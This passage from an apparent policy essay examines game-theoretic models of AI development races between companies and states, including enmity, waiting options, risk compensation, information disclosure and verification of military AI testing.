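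Gan also looked at why the companies race. They want to win a commercial prize, and each counts only part of the harm that its own speed could cause. The chance of catastrophe is 33 percent with only the contest for the prize, 12 percent with only the neglected harm, and 75 percent with both. The two causes correspond to the second and fourth steps of the race-to-the-bottom argument, and in this model at least, each makes the other much worse.

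Two states would have to keep a common rule with no one to enforce it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applied the same framework to two countries and found that a pause can last only while each can detect a secret advance by the other and respond in time. The lack of a higher authority therefore strengthens the case that states will race.

In practice, states and companies differ less than the theory suggests. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees one AI race among a handful of companies and another between two superpowers, and thinks neither is meaningfully regulated. Liability also restrains companies imperfectly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that they have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread out, delayed or hard to trace to its source.

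### States have no customers who can leave

Customers sometimes pay for safety even when the law does not require it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes a provider that sells access to an AI model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. If the chatbot misbehaves, the agencies bear the cost. The provider isn't liable and its reputation doesn't suffer, but it can still have a reason to make the model safer because the agencies are willing to pay for safety.

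People who live near a battlefield can't switch to an army with a better targeting aid the way customers can switch companies. If a state loses nothing when it is caught neglecting safety, the long version of Han and colleagues' race loses one of its main reasons for caution, and the setback risk required for caution goes back up to 64 percent.

But customers can also reward haste. In Han and colleagues' game, an unsafe developer competing with a safe one takes 60 percent of the market as long as nobody discovers that it is unsafe. The effect of customers on safety therefore depends on whether they can tell a safe product from an unsafe one. A state without customers also escapes the pressure to rush.

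In the military case, the only customer is the armed forces. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) observes that in the United States, companies currently have the strongest motivation and ability to build powerful AI. The Pentagon buys from them, and in 2025 it made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. An army can refuse a targeting aid that endangers its own soldiers, which gives companies a reason to make the aid safer for the army, but a weaker reason to make it safer for anyone else. If the army is in a hurry, it may also prefer a supplier that tests less.

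### Enmity is higher, but not for every weapon

A state that loses a race might also lose a war, whereas a company can usually find something else to sell. Enmity is therefore probably higher between states, and in the model, higher enmity means less safety at any gap smaller than the enmity.

Emery-Xu and colleagues give two reasons why enmity can be high. The states may already be bitter rivals, or losing this race may seriously damage their security. They suggest that American officials accepted risks in building the atomic bomb because they feared Germany, and would not have accepted them if Britain had been the competitor. But they expect even bitter rivals to cut few corners on safety over a new fighter jet or tank, because coming second would do little harm to their security.

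I think the most important limit on applying the model to military AI is that hostility between two governments does not by itself determine how much either would lose by fielding one system later. A targeting aid that speeds up artillery is much more like a new tank than like the first atomic bomb. If its enmity is 0.1, a gap of 0.1 is enough for the leader to keep complete safety, and the disaster risk is zero.

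Where enmity is high, states also have fewer ways to lower it. Bova and colleagues studied a "windfall clause", under which companies promise to give away much of any enormous profits from AI, so losing hurts less because the winner keeps less. Suppose enmity is 0.8, the winner gives away half, and the companies regard these gifts as 40 percent as bad as a disaster. Enmity in effect falls to 0.5, and at a gap of 0.2 the disaster risk drops from 75 to 60 percent. This works because money is easy to divide, but it is hard to imagine a state handing half of a military advantage to its rival. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that nations share technology and run joint projects, but these are more plausible among states that already trust each other.

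States may also differ in how much they mind a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues suppose that democracies mind more than autocracies, because they tend to take more care to limit casualties in war. In their model, a democracy chooses less safety when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy. The model shows how a careless competitor could lead a careful one to take less care, but it only assumes that autocracies care less about accidents.

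### Secrecy hides both capabilities and failures

The worked example assumed that each state knows the gap exactly. States often go to great lengths to keep rivals from knowing it. The Soviet Union ran its biological weapons program in "closed cities" that were missing from most maps and off-limits even to its own citizens. Secrecy can make a race safer or more dangerous depending on how decisive the race is, so it doesn't simply strengthen the result of Armstrong and colleagues.

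Secrecy makes unsafe work harder to expose. An outsider who doesn't know that a laboratory exists is unlikely to find out that it skipped its tests. In Han and colleagues' game, secrecy therefore removes a penalty for unsafe play. It also makes a promise of caution harder to check, which matters most when the promise comes from the side that is behind.

### Many systems and no finish line

In the basic model, the winner takes the only prize and the loser's work goes unused. Military AI differs because armies buy many systems for many jobs, and the side with the second-best targeting aid still uses it.

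If the loser's system can also cause a disaster, the race becomes more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues extended their model to let overall safety depend partly on the loser. Each state then bears fewer of the consequences of its own choice and has less reason to be careful. In the version where neither state knows its own capability or its rival's, with an enmity of 0.8 and equal weight for winner and loser, each state chooses 40 percent less safety unless it was already choosing complete safety.

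Having many systems also makes each race less important, which weakens the incentive to give up safety. A state that fields its drone software late may be early with its intelligence software. Its overall strength also depends on training, supplies and luck, so decisiveness is likely to be low. Because the competition has no fixed end, the army may have to rely on a badly tested system long after its lead is gone. States can also watch each other and adjust, which a model where each state chooses only once leaves out.

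The long race between developers is a closer match, but market income has no direct military equivalent. The closest is probably the day-to-day usefulness of a working system. An army that loses soldiers or has to withdraw its targeting aid when a system fails is itself set back, and this may keep it careful even without customers. A failure that mostly harms other people would not have the same effect.

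The assumption that every safety improvement reduces performance is also doubtful for weapons. A targeting aid that mistakes buses for missile launchers wastes shells, so fixing it makes the army both safer and stronger. A state has no competitive reason to skip such fixes unless the delay would hurt it more than the improvement would help. States do face a trade-off with precautions that take time and add nothing a commander values in battle.

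For most individual systems, then, the model probably exaggerates the temptation to give up safety. It fits much better if a government believes that one technology will settle the whole rivalry. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. A government that takes this literally has high enmity and believes the race has a finish line, so it will accept large risks when the race looks close, even if leading in AI turns out not to settle the rivalry.

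## When do rivals hold back instead of rushing?

In the basic costly-safety race model, each state sets its safety level once and must accept the outcome. A real defense ministry that distrusts a new system can also keep it in the laboratory for another year. Stafford and colleagues modeled this option and found that two rival states with no authority above them sometimes choose to wait.

### A race with the option to wait

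Two states may be developing the same technology, such as an AI adviser that reads intelligence reports and warns of attacks. A reliable adviser could decide a crisis in its owner's favor, but an unreliable one could mistake a military exercise for an attack and recommend a first strike, which would be a disaster for both countries.

Each state's knowledge of the technology is at level 1, 2 or 3. A state at level 3 has mastered it, so its version always works and never causes a disaster. In each period, a state at level 2 can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build (full deployment), deploy a weaker version it understands better (partial deployment), or wait. A state at level 1 has no weaker version, so it either deploys fully or waits. At the end of each period, each state below level 3 has some chance of moving up a level.

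An attempt to deploy can win the race, cause a disaster or have no effect, in which case the race continues. If both states deploy, the more powerful version goes first. Winning does a state no harm, and losing does it harm equal to its enmity, a number between 0 and 1. A disaster does both states a harm of 1, so it is always worse than losing.

In the main example, a state has a 25 percent chance of moving up a level in each period. If each full deployment carries an 18 percent risk of disaster, a single attempt turns out as follows:

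| Knowledge | What the state does | Wins | Causes a disaster | Nothing happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Deploys fully | 32% | 18% | 50% |
| Level 2 | Deploys partially | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| Level 2 | Deploys fully | 77% | 18% | 5% |

The top two rows involve equally powerful technology, but the state that has learned more runs a much smaller risk with it. A state can therefore reduce its risk by waiting to learn more, but its rival may win in the meantime.

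Militaries can also set up real weapons more boldly or more cautiously. President Eisenhower gave American commanders in Europe authority to use nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion if they could not reach him. He knew this increased the danger that "something foolish down the chain of command" would start a nuclear war. Locks that require a secret code, which commanders would receive in a crisis, make the same arsenal safer but slower to use.

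### When waiting pays

Suppose the leader is at level 2, the laggard is at level 1, and their enmity is 0.3. Their behavior depends on how dangerous a full deployment is. The thresholds below come from Stafford and colleagues, and the last column follows from the numbers in their example.

| Risk of each full deployment | Leader | Laggard | Both, if the laggard catches up | Disaster risk of the whole race |
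|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 17% | Deploys fully | Deploys fully | Deploy fully | Up to 18% |
| About 17% to 20% | Deploys partially | Waits | Deploy fully | 9% to 10% |
| Above about 20% | Waits | Waits | Deploy partially | 4% |

In the bottom row, the laggard has a 43 percent chance of catching up before the leader masters the technology. If it does, the tied states deploy their weaker versions, which ends in disaster about 9 percent of the time. The chance that the laggard catches up and disaster follows is therefore just under 4 percent.

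The leader stops deploying at about 20 percent, even though the risk of its weaker version is still 5 percent, because it has less to fear from its rival catching up. Above that level, both states would be more careful in a tie, so the leader can keep learning. The leader deploys below 20 percent because it wants to win before a tie leads both states to deploy fully.

These are best cases, because where several outcomes are stable, Stafford and colleagues report the one with the lowest disaster risk. Above 20 percent, two tied states, like the hunters in Jervis's Stag Hunt, could still both deploy fully if each expected the other to. The model therefore shows only that it is possible for hostile states to hold back without an enforcer.

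### How safer technology can make a race more dangerous

Suppose engineers lower the risk of a full deployment from 22 to 16 percent. Both states stop waiting and deploy fully, and the disaster risk of the whole race rises from 4 to 17 percent. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation, in which people respond to a safer technology by using it more boldly. In this example, even lowering the deployment risk to 6 percent would leave the race more dangerous than it was at 22 percent.

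Once both states are deploying fully, they can't respond to safety improvements by deploying more, so further improvements lower the disaster risk. Cutting the risk from 16 to 8 percent, for example, roughly halves the disaster risk. More hostile states deploy fully at higher levels of risk. At an enmity of 0.6, both states in the example deploy fully until the risk reaches about 30 percent, so going from 22 to 16 percent lowers the disaster risk from about 24 to 17 percent. Safety research is therefore more likely to backfire between states that are only moderately hostile, because they can respond to lower risk by giving up their caution.

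Stafford and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the major powers had refrained from fielding fully autonomous weapons for fear of horrific mistakes, and that partial progress on safety might persuade governments that the weapons were safe enough to use. They suggest that researchers could sometimes wait to share such progress until it is large, or work on making a less powerful version of the weapons safe so that states choose it instead.

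The argument for risk compensation in military AI doesn't include an example of a weapon that caused more harm because it was safer, so it remains a prediction. It also applies only to systems that states are holding back because of the danger. If armies already use a targeting aid as boldly as they can, training it to recognize civilian buses won't make them use it more boldly.

### The capable laggard

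A laggard that is almost certain to lose if it waits has little reason to be careful. In the extreme case where waiting means certain defeat, it gains from deploying whenever

enmity × chance of winning > (1 − enmity) × chance of disaster.

At an enmity of 0.8, the laggard will accept up to four percentage points of disaster risk for each point it gains in its chance of winning. At 0.3, it will accept less than half a point. A laggard therefore gambles only if it is hostile enough and its technology has a decent chance of working. A reckless laggard also gives the leader a reason to hurry, because winning early can end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

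A strong, hostile laggard becomes more careful if it catches up, because it can get the same performance at less risk and has an even chance of mastering the technology first. In that case, a tie is safer than a gap. A weaker or less hostile laggard waits while it is behind and starts deploying once it has caught up, which makes a tie more dangerous.

Tied states may also have no reason to deploy before one of them masters the technology. If both wait, each expects to lose half the time, at an average cost of half its enmity. Deploying partially can spare a state this loss only if the attempt ends the race, which in the example happens half the time, and it carries a 5 percent risk of disaster. Waiting is therefore at least as good if

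0.5 × enmity / 2 ≤ 0.05,

or if enmity is at most 0.2, provided that full deployment is clearly more dangerous.

In the basic model, close races are the most dangerous because the better performer always wins. When luck instead decides each attempt and both states can keep learning, a state that catches up has more to gain from patience. Which model fits better depends on whether a government can wait and see.

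If the danger comes from a frustrated laggard, other countries could in theory make the race safer by helping the laggard catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Stafford and colleagues warn against treating this as general advice, because helping a weak laggard could turn it into a capable one that is still behind, which is the dangerous case. They think it may be better to reduce enmity, because doing so never increases the disaster risk in their model.

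### Misjudging the danger

Both states in the model know exactly how risky each deployment is, but real states often won't, especially with machine-learning systems whose failures are hard to predict from a sample of tests. Suppose the risk of a full deployment is 25 percent, but both states believe it is 15 percent. At an enmity of 0.3, they will both deploy fully, and the disaster risk will be about 27 percent instead of 4 percent.

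Tests that reveal a danger may persuade states to wait, while partial fixes may encourage them to deploy. A state that skips the tests may never discover a danger that would have given it reason to wait.

### Slowing down without an enforcer

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two AI companies that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and the technology is safe as long as neither company gets ahead of that research. If either does, both risk a disaster that would end their profits forever. Each company's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's.

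In one example, safety research moves at half the companies' top speed. At top speed, a company raises the growth rate of its own profits by 2 and lowers its rival's by 1. Each company's profits therefore grow at a rate of 1 if both race and 0.5 if both slow to the pace of safety research. Racing together adds 0.5 to each company's growth rate, so it is worthwhile only if disasters strike at a rate below 0.5.

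A company whose rival is going to race anyway faces a different choice. By slowing to half speed, it gives up 1 in growth and still suffers from its rival's progress. For a disaster rate that is constant whenever the technology is ahead of safety research, this gives three cases:

| Disaster rate | What the companies can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing or keeping pace with safety research |
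| Above 1 | Keeping pace with safety research |

Between 0.5 and 1, the companies are in another Stag Hunt, where both would rather slow down together but neither wants to do it alone. Above 1, racing forever is no longer stable, because a company gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't. A leader may pause until its rival catches up, since the two can then keep pace with safety research together.

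Below 0.5, both companies are better off racing than if both slowed down, so this is not a race to the bottom, at least for them. The public might still be much worse off, because the companies in the model ignore harm to everyone else.

Fudenberg and Koh also found that faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, because companies gain less from running ahead of it. This is consistent with the point about risk compensation, since a lower chance of disaster once companies are ahead favors racing, as it can in the model by Stafford and colleagues. The effect of a safety advance on a race therefore depends on whether it raises the level of capability that people can handle safely or makes it less dangerous to exceed that level.

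### Stopping for good

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if all his competitors paused too. He said, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but thought an enforceable deal would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use this exchange to introduce a model in which each company develops its technology until it decides to stop, and can never start again. In the model, developing new technology is dangerous, but using existing technology is safe.

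If the companies see each other's decisions immediately, the race has a limit. Beyond a certain point, each would rather stop if the other does too, so either can stop knowing that its rival will see this and follow. The risk of disaster can still be very high by then. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a company whose rival never started would stop after 1.9 units of time, with a 44 percent chance of disaster by then. Two active rivals can continue until 3.5, by which time the chance is 78 percent.

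Even this limit can disappear if companies are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. A company that stops then falls behind while its rival, unaware, keeps developing and adding to the danger. If the delay is long enough, both companies may race until a disaster happens. Distrust makes this worse. In a simplified version of the model, if each company suspects strongly enough that its rival would never stop, every stable outcome ends in disaster. Faster detection doesn't always help, because it also makes it more attractive to let the rival stop first.

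### From companies to states

Fudenberg and Koh suggest in footnotes to both papers that their models might also describe competition between the United States and China. Their reasoning about expectations probably carries over best. A government, like a company, may be willing to slow down only if its rival does too, and it can discourage cheating by threatening to speed up again. Neither a conditional slowdown nor a threat requires a world government, although the threat works only if the government learns about the cheating in time.

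Other parts fit less well. A company earns money every day, whereas a military advantage matters most in a war or a crisis. A government that expects war next year will give little weight to dangers that build up over a decade, and in the September model this impatience favors racing. But governments probably care more than companies do about harm to their own citizens, which should make it easier for them to hold back. The September model is also closer to ordinary weapons testing, because an army that delays a system for a year can return to full speed afterward.

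The biggest difference between these models and military AI is in what counts as a disaster. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, a disaster wipes out everything for both sides, and Stafford and colleagues have in mind events such as an accidental nuclear war. An AI system that warns of missile attacks could plausibly cause a disaster on that scale, but a targeting aid that mistakes a bus for a launcher almost certainly wouldn't, even if it killed everyone on board. Fear of a shared disaster may therefore make states hold back on a few very dangerous systems, but it gives them little reason to do so on the many smaller ones.

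### What people did in a race experiment

Players in these models calculate exactly how much risk is worth taking. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They paired participants recruited online and asked each to play a company developing a technology.

The rules resembled those of Han and colleagues' race between developers. In every round, unsafe development moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and also paid more. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the race lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

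A player who won or tied could still suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. As in the earlier model, the chance of a setback rose with the player's share of unsafe rounds, up to a fixed maximum for a player who was always unsafe. That maximum was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the pair. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants.

The data supported neither of the two main hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered. They expected more safe choices at 90 percent risk than at 60 percent but found no significant difference. They also expected people's general willingness to take risks, measured before the race, to predict unsafe choices, but it did not. They later added a 10 percent condition, and from the second round on, players in the two higher-risk conditions were not significantly safer than players in that one.

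The first result doesn't fit the theory well. Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies and found that at 60 percent risk, always being unsafe was a stable choice. At 90 percent, the only stable strategy was to start safe and then copy the rival's last move. Players therefore had a good reason to be more careful at 90 percent, but apparently they were not. If governments respond to danger as weakly as these players did, raising the risk may not produce the restraint the models predict.

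The clearest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found was that players tended to follow their rivals. If a player had just played safe and the two were level, an unsafe move by the rival nearly doubled the odds that the player would be unsafe in the next round. Players who were unsafe in the first round also tended to be unsafe later.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step of lead was associated with about 26 percent lower odds of an unsafe choice. This result was barely statistically significant, and it lost significance when the researchers excluded players' first-round choices. If a player had just been unsafe against a safe rival, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction, with a bigger lead linked to more unsafe play. The researchers found these patterns only after their original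 hypotheses had failed, and they caution that the patterns don't establish cause and effect.

### What players can tell us about governments

The experiment shows that a race can produce a lot of unsafe behavior among people who were not especially fond of risk. It also makes it plausible that government leaders, like these players, would take shortcuts such as skipping tests if they learned that a rival had done so.

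Each player was one person making a choice every minute or so, but a government has testers, lawyers, generals and budget officials who can slow a bad decision down or make it worse. The players risked some money, whereas a government may be risking a war. The players could also see their rival's last move, progress and accumulated risk on screen, and few defense ministries know that much about a rival's test program. A government that can't see the other side's shortcuts may copy fewer of them, or it may imagine shortcuts the other side never took.

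A setback in the experiment hurt only the player who suffered it, so the results don't show how people treat a danger they share with a rival or impose on strangers. They also don't show whether rivalry itself made the players less careful, because every participant had a rival. Testing that would have required a second group who developed the same technology without rivals.

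## Does knowing more about a rival make the race safer?

A defense ministry usually has to guess both how capable a rival's AI is and how carefully the rival tests it. Flying a new drone at an air show reveals something about what a state can build but nothing about its test program, while publishing its rules for testing software does the reverse. Most of the formal work deals with openness about capabilities, which it finds calms some rivals and alarms others.

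### Close rivals and distant ones

Emery-Xu and colleagues compared three versions of their model of a race between two states. Each state knows both states' capabilities in the public-information case, only its own in the private-information case, and neither in the no-information case. Armstrong and colleagues thought the no-information case came close to AI research in 2013, when organizations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

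In every version, a state's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and an upper limit u. Dropping every precaution adds only 1 to performance, so when u is high, capability usually matters more than dropping precautions.

The arithmetic is simplest if decisiveness has no limit and the better performer always wins. With public information, the leader's safety is then the gap divided by the enmity, up to complete safety. With private information, a state with capability x and enmity e chooses a safety level of

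min(1, x / (1 + e)).

A weak state expects to be behind, so it gambles. A strong state expects to win anyway and can afford to be careful. At an enmity of 0.5, two pairs of rivals show how much this matters:

| Capabilities | Disaster risk, public information | Disaster risk, private information |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 and 2.4 | 80% | 0% |
| 0.7 and 0.1 | 0% | 53% |

In the top row, both states are strong. If neither knows the other's capability, both keep complete safety. Once they learn that they are almost level, they cut safety to stay in front. In the bottom row, the stronger state would take less risk if it knew how far behind its rival was. Without that knowledge, it sees only that its own capability is low, so it takes a large risk to beat a rival that would not have caught up anyway.

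Albert Einstein later described something like the bottom row when he said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

### Which effect is larger?

Averaging over all possible pairs shows which effect is larger. If u is at least 1 + e, the average disaster risk is

e/u − e²/(3u²) with public information, and

(1 + e)²/(3u²) with private information.

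At an enmity of 0.5, this gives:

| Upper limit u | Public information | Private information | No information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 30% | 33% | 0% |
| 3 | 16% | 8% | 0% |

Public information is slightly safer than private information in the top row and twice as dangerous in the bottom row. With public information, the danger comes from pairs of states whose capabilities are less than 0.5 apart. Doubling u from 1.5 to 3 reduces the share of such pairs from 56 to 31 percent. With private information, the danger comes from pairs in which both states' capabilities are below 1.5, and the same change reduces their share from 100 to 25 percent. A wider spread of capabilities therefore reduces the danger more when information is private.

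Public information becomes the more dangerous case once u exceeds ((1 + e)² + e²)/(3e), which is about 1.67 when enmity, e, is 0.5. The published article by Emery-Xu and colleagues has (1 + e)³ in place of (1 + e)², which would raise that threshold to 2.42. The square follows from the safety levels they derive, and their broader argument doesn't depend on the difference.

The answer also depends on enmity. When enmity is 0.1, a plausible value for something like a targeting aid, secrecy becomes safer only once u exceeds about 4. At a u of 2, the average risk is 5 percent with public information and 10 percent with private information.

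The effect of adding competitors depends on what they know about each other. At an enmity of 0.5 and a u of 4, going from two competitors to five raises the average risk from 12 to 27 percent with public information. With private information, the risk falls slightly, from 4.7 to 4.0 percent, because only weak competitors gamble and the best of five is less likely to be weak than the better of two.

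### The safety of knowing nothing

With no information, both states have an even chance of winning. Suppose each has chosen safety level s, and one considers a small further cut. The cut raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by u, and winning is worth e × s more than losing. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs a greater risk of disaster. Cutting therefore pays only if

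e × s / u > 1/2.

At an enmity of 0.5, both states always keep complete safety when u is 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues found that this version was always the safest, and called the general pattern "the curse of too much information". Emery-Xu and colleagues confirmed that learning only their own capability never makes states safer, even when luck affects who wins.

This result is hard to use as advice because an army learns how good its targeting aid is mainly by testing it, and the same tests reveal the aid's faults. In the model, a state can be ignorant of its capability and still choose complete safety. A real army that skipped tests to stay ignorant would also miss those faults, making the aid less safe.

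### What luck changes

Openness about capabilities looks better when luck also affects who wins. If two rivals know they are level, an extra 0.01 of performance raises the chance of winning by about m/4 percentage points, where m is decisiveness, the degree to which performance rather than luck determines the winner. That is 5 points if m is 20 but only 1.25 points if m is 5. As decisiveness falls, the temptation to cut safety drops quickly, especially for the close rivals who were causing the danger.

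A state becomes more careful as races become less decisive, but less so if it can't see how close its rival is. It then has to allow for rivals who are far ahead, far behind or close, and luck matters much only against the close ones.

In the main example by Emery-Xu and colleagues, with an enmity of 0.9 and a u of 1.44, public information is safer until m reaches about 6, where a performance lead of 0.1 wins 65 percent of the time. Above that value, public information is more dangerous. But if the better performer always wins, the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of 49 percent whether or not information is public. In this example, openness therefore does the most harm in races that are fairly decisive but where luck still plays a part.

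Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that states should be open about capabilities early in a technology's development, when nobody knows what extra effort will achieve, and more secretive near the end. They also warn against unfounded hype, because officials who believe progress is fast and certain will behave as if the race were decisive.

Enmity and decisiveness are probably both low for most military AI, and in the model that makes openness about capabilities safer than secrecy. The model gives the opposite result when two closely matched governments both expect a technology to be decisive, which is also when they are least likely to share information. These versions of the race leave out how states respond to each other over time, and Fudenberg and Koh found that mutual restraint is harder when capabilities stay hidden until deployment.

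### Four races from the Cold War and after

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with four historical cases. The best known is the race to build intercontinental missiles. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. In 1961 the Americans learned that the Soviets had 4 missiles, compared with their own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the mistaken belief in a Soviet lead pushed the United States into a risky buildup.

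The dates fit this argument badly. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so most of the buildup came after it learned it was far ahead. The example is also about the number of missiles, which is little evidence of how carefully anyone tested them.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the space race as their example of close rivals who can see each other's progress. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite program little priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States then hurried, failed in a December attempt, and launched its first satellite in January 1958. Sputnik does look like a public demonstration that caused haste, although Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that the space race probably carried less risk than other races.

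In their other two cases, countries stayed out of a race or avoided starting one. Argentina and Brazil could have built nuclear weapons but didn't, which Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute partly to everyone knowing how far behind they were. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also rewarded restraint with access to civilian technology, which could explain as much of their restraint. South Africa secretly assembled a nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990 without provoking its rivals into a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues classify this as a small gap, but South Africa was far behind the superpowers. The four cases help illustrate the model but do little to confirm it.

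The missile case does show a practical problem, which is that a government's public claims about its weapons can be false, as Khrushchev's were. Sputnik convinced people because anyone with a radio could hear it. Military AI is more like the missiles than Sputnik in this respect. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report from CNAS, the think tank where Scharre works, points out that governments may find it harder to judge who is ahead as military strength moves into software. It adds that AI could also make this easier by improving intelligence collection.

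### What a state could show about its tests

A state can reveal how it tests its military AI without revealing its strength. CNAS discusses this as one of several confidence-building measures, which are steps states take to prevent unintended war. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline between their leaders in 1963 and agreed in 1972 on rules to keep their warships from provoking each other.

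The CNAS proposal would have states publish details of their test processes while keeping technical capabilities secret. The United States already does something similar with legal reviews of new weapons. It encourages other countries to carry out strict reviews but doesn't share its own reviews of particular weapons.

An army with a new targeting aid could publish its rule that every such aid must work for ordinary soldiers in bad weather while an opposing team tries to fool it. It could also name the official who can refuse approval. But it would not want to publish that the aid mistakes a certain truck for a rocket launcher in fog, because an enemy could then use those trucks as decoys. This problem is especially serious for machine learning, because a full report of the worst failures testers found is close to a set of instructions for fooling the system.

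Summary figures could give away less, since an enemy would learn little from them about any single weapon. A state might reveal how many of its AI systems failed their first operational test last year, or how long the tests took on average, without saying which systems failed or why. A rival would be suspicious of a failure rate of zero, but a rate of one in three would suggest that the testers were doing their job.

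CNAS raises an objection to its own proposal. If other countries learn how to test well, their weapons will work better, so each state has to decide whether reliable or unreliable enemy systems are more dangerous. A reliable missile-warning system is surely better for everybody, since a false alarm could start a nuclear war. But many generals would prefer that an enemy's targeting aid fail to find their rocket launchers, though civilians near the launchers might want it to work properly. Openness about testing is therefore easiest to justify for systems whose failures would hurt both sides.

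### Could a rival check?

Anyone can publish an impressive test manual and ignore it. CNAS accepts that common international standards for testing military AI could not be enforced or verified, but thinks they could still help like-minded states agree on good practice. An article in Lawfare makes the related point about AI that lying is easier when a technology leaves little evidence of planned wrongdoing.

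Inspections are the usual answer to this problem in arms control. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why states seldom accept them. An inspection must reveal enough to catch a cheater, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather attack or rearm than keep the deal. A deal is impossible if no inspection can meet both conditions.

Their model shows how the need for inspection grows with the temptation to cheat. Suppose a state considers secretly building a banned weapon. The attempt costs 1 and has a 10 percent chance of succeeding in each period. The state loses a deal worth 10 if inspectors catch it or if the weapon appears. Leaving out discounting, inspectors can deter it if

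(0.1 + 0.9 × chance of detection) × 10 ≥ 0.1 × value of the weapon − 1.

A 22 percent chance of detection is enough if the weapon is worth 40, but inspectors need a 67 percent chance if it is worth 80. Reaching that level may mean visiting bases and factories that the state has good reasons to hide.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships because spies could easily watch a shipyard for the years it took to build one. They reached no agreement on aircraft or armies. A factory could switch quickly from civilian planes to bombers, so only inspections could have enforced a limit, and Britain refused them. It feared that inspectors would discover what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", meaning Britain's small stocks of war material.

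Tests of military AI resemble those aircraft factories more than the shipyards, because much of the work happens on computers inside secure buildings, next to secrets unrelated to testing. Satellite images might show a field trial, but not whether the testers tried hard to make the system fail. Inspectors would also be looking for shortcuts, such as skipping a trial or accepting a bad result, which leave less evidence than missiles do.

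Negotiators have sometimes found ways to verify compliance while limiting what inspections reveal. In the talks that led to the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, the United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realized it couldn't accept them on its own soil. The two sides eventually settled on narrower inspections. At one Soviet missile factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing details of any other missile made there.

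An equivalent for AI testing would cover a few narrow questions, such as whether an independent office had tested a system before soldiers received it. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party trusted by both sides could see everything and report only whether a state had complied. Even then, a report of compliance would show only that the test took place, not whether the system passed.

Rivals can check some aspects of each other's military AI without on-site inspections. CNAS notes that outsiders can't read an autonomous drone's code but can watch how it behaves near a border, and it proposes rules for such encounters based on the 1972 naval agreement. If a drone keeps breaking the rules, rivals have a reason to doubt how well its owner tested it. Following the rules on routine patrols is weaker evidence of care, because the drone may still fail in conditions that those patrols never produce.

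### Reassurance and exploitation

If a rival does believe that a state tests thoroughly, that belief reassures the rival enough to test as well in a Stag Hunt, but it doesn't stop the rival from rushing in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

In the costly-safety race model, a leader can safely disclose that it is taking full precautions only if its lead is at least as large as the enmity between the competitors. A close and hostile rival could exploit that information.

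Outside the model, how much a disclosure helps a rival depends a good deal on what the state reveals. A general who knows that the enemy's new targeting aid will stay in testing until next spring knows when to attack. Knowing that the enemy tests its software against decoys would help that general much less. A state can therefore publish its methods and standards at fairly low risk while keeping its schedules secret.

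CNAS sees little downside to careful testing in peacetime but expects delay to become a more serious disadvantage in wartime. A peacetime promise to test will therefore reassure a rival less about what would happen in a war. Openness can also add to the pressure to rush if it makes a state feel exposed. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the more confident countries are that they could retaliate after a nuclear attack, the less reason they have to take dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear forces. Test results that revealed a weakness in those forces could undermine that confidence.

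### When the reports stop

Some states have published more about their weapons tests than any of these proposals ask for. A state can also stop publishing, as the United States has done by withdrawing test reports from public view. A state that does this benefits because its rivals lose an easy source of information about its weapons' faults.

The rival also loses evidence of caution that would be hard to fake. A government has reasons to praise its own weapons and few reasons to invent failures, so a report that criticizes a weapon is fairly good evidence that somebody tested it honestly. Once the reports stop, the rival can't easily tell whether the state is testing as much as before and hiding the results, or testing less.

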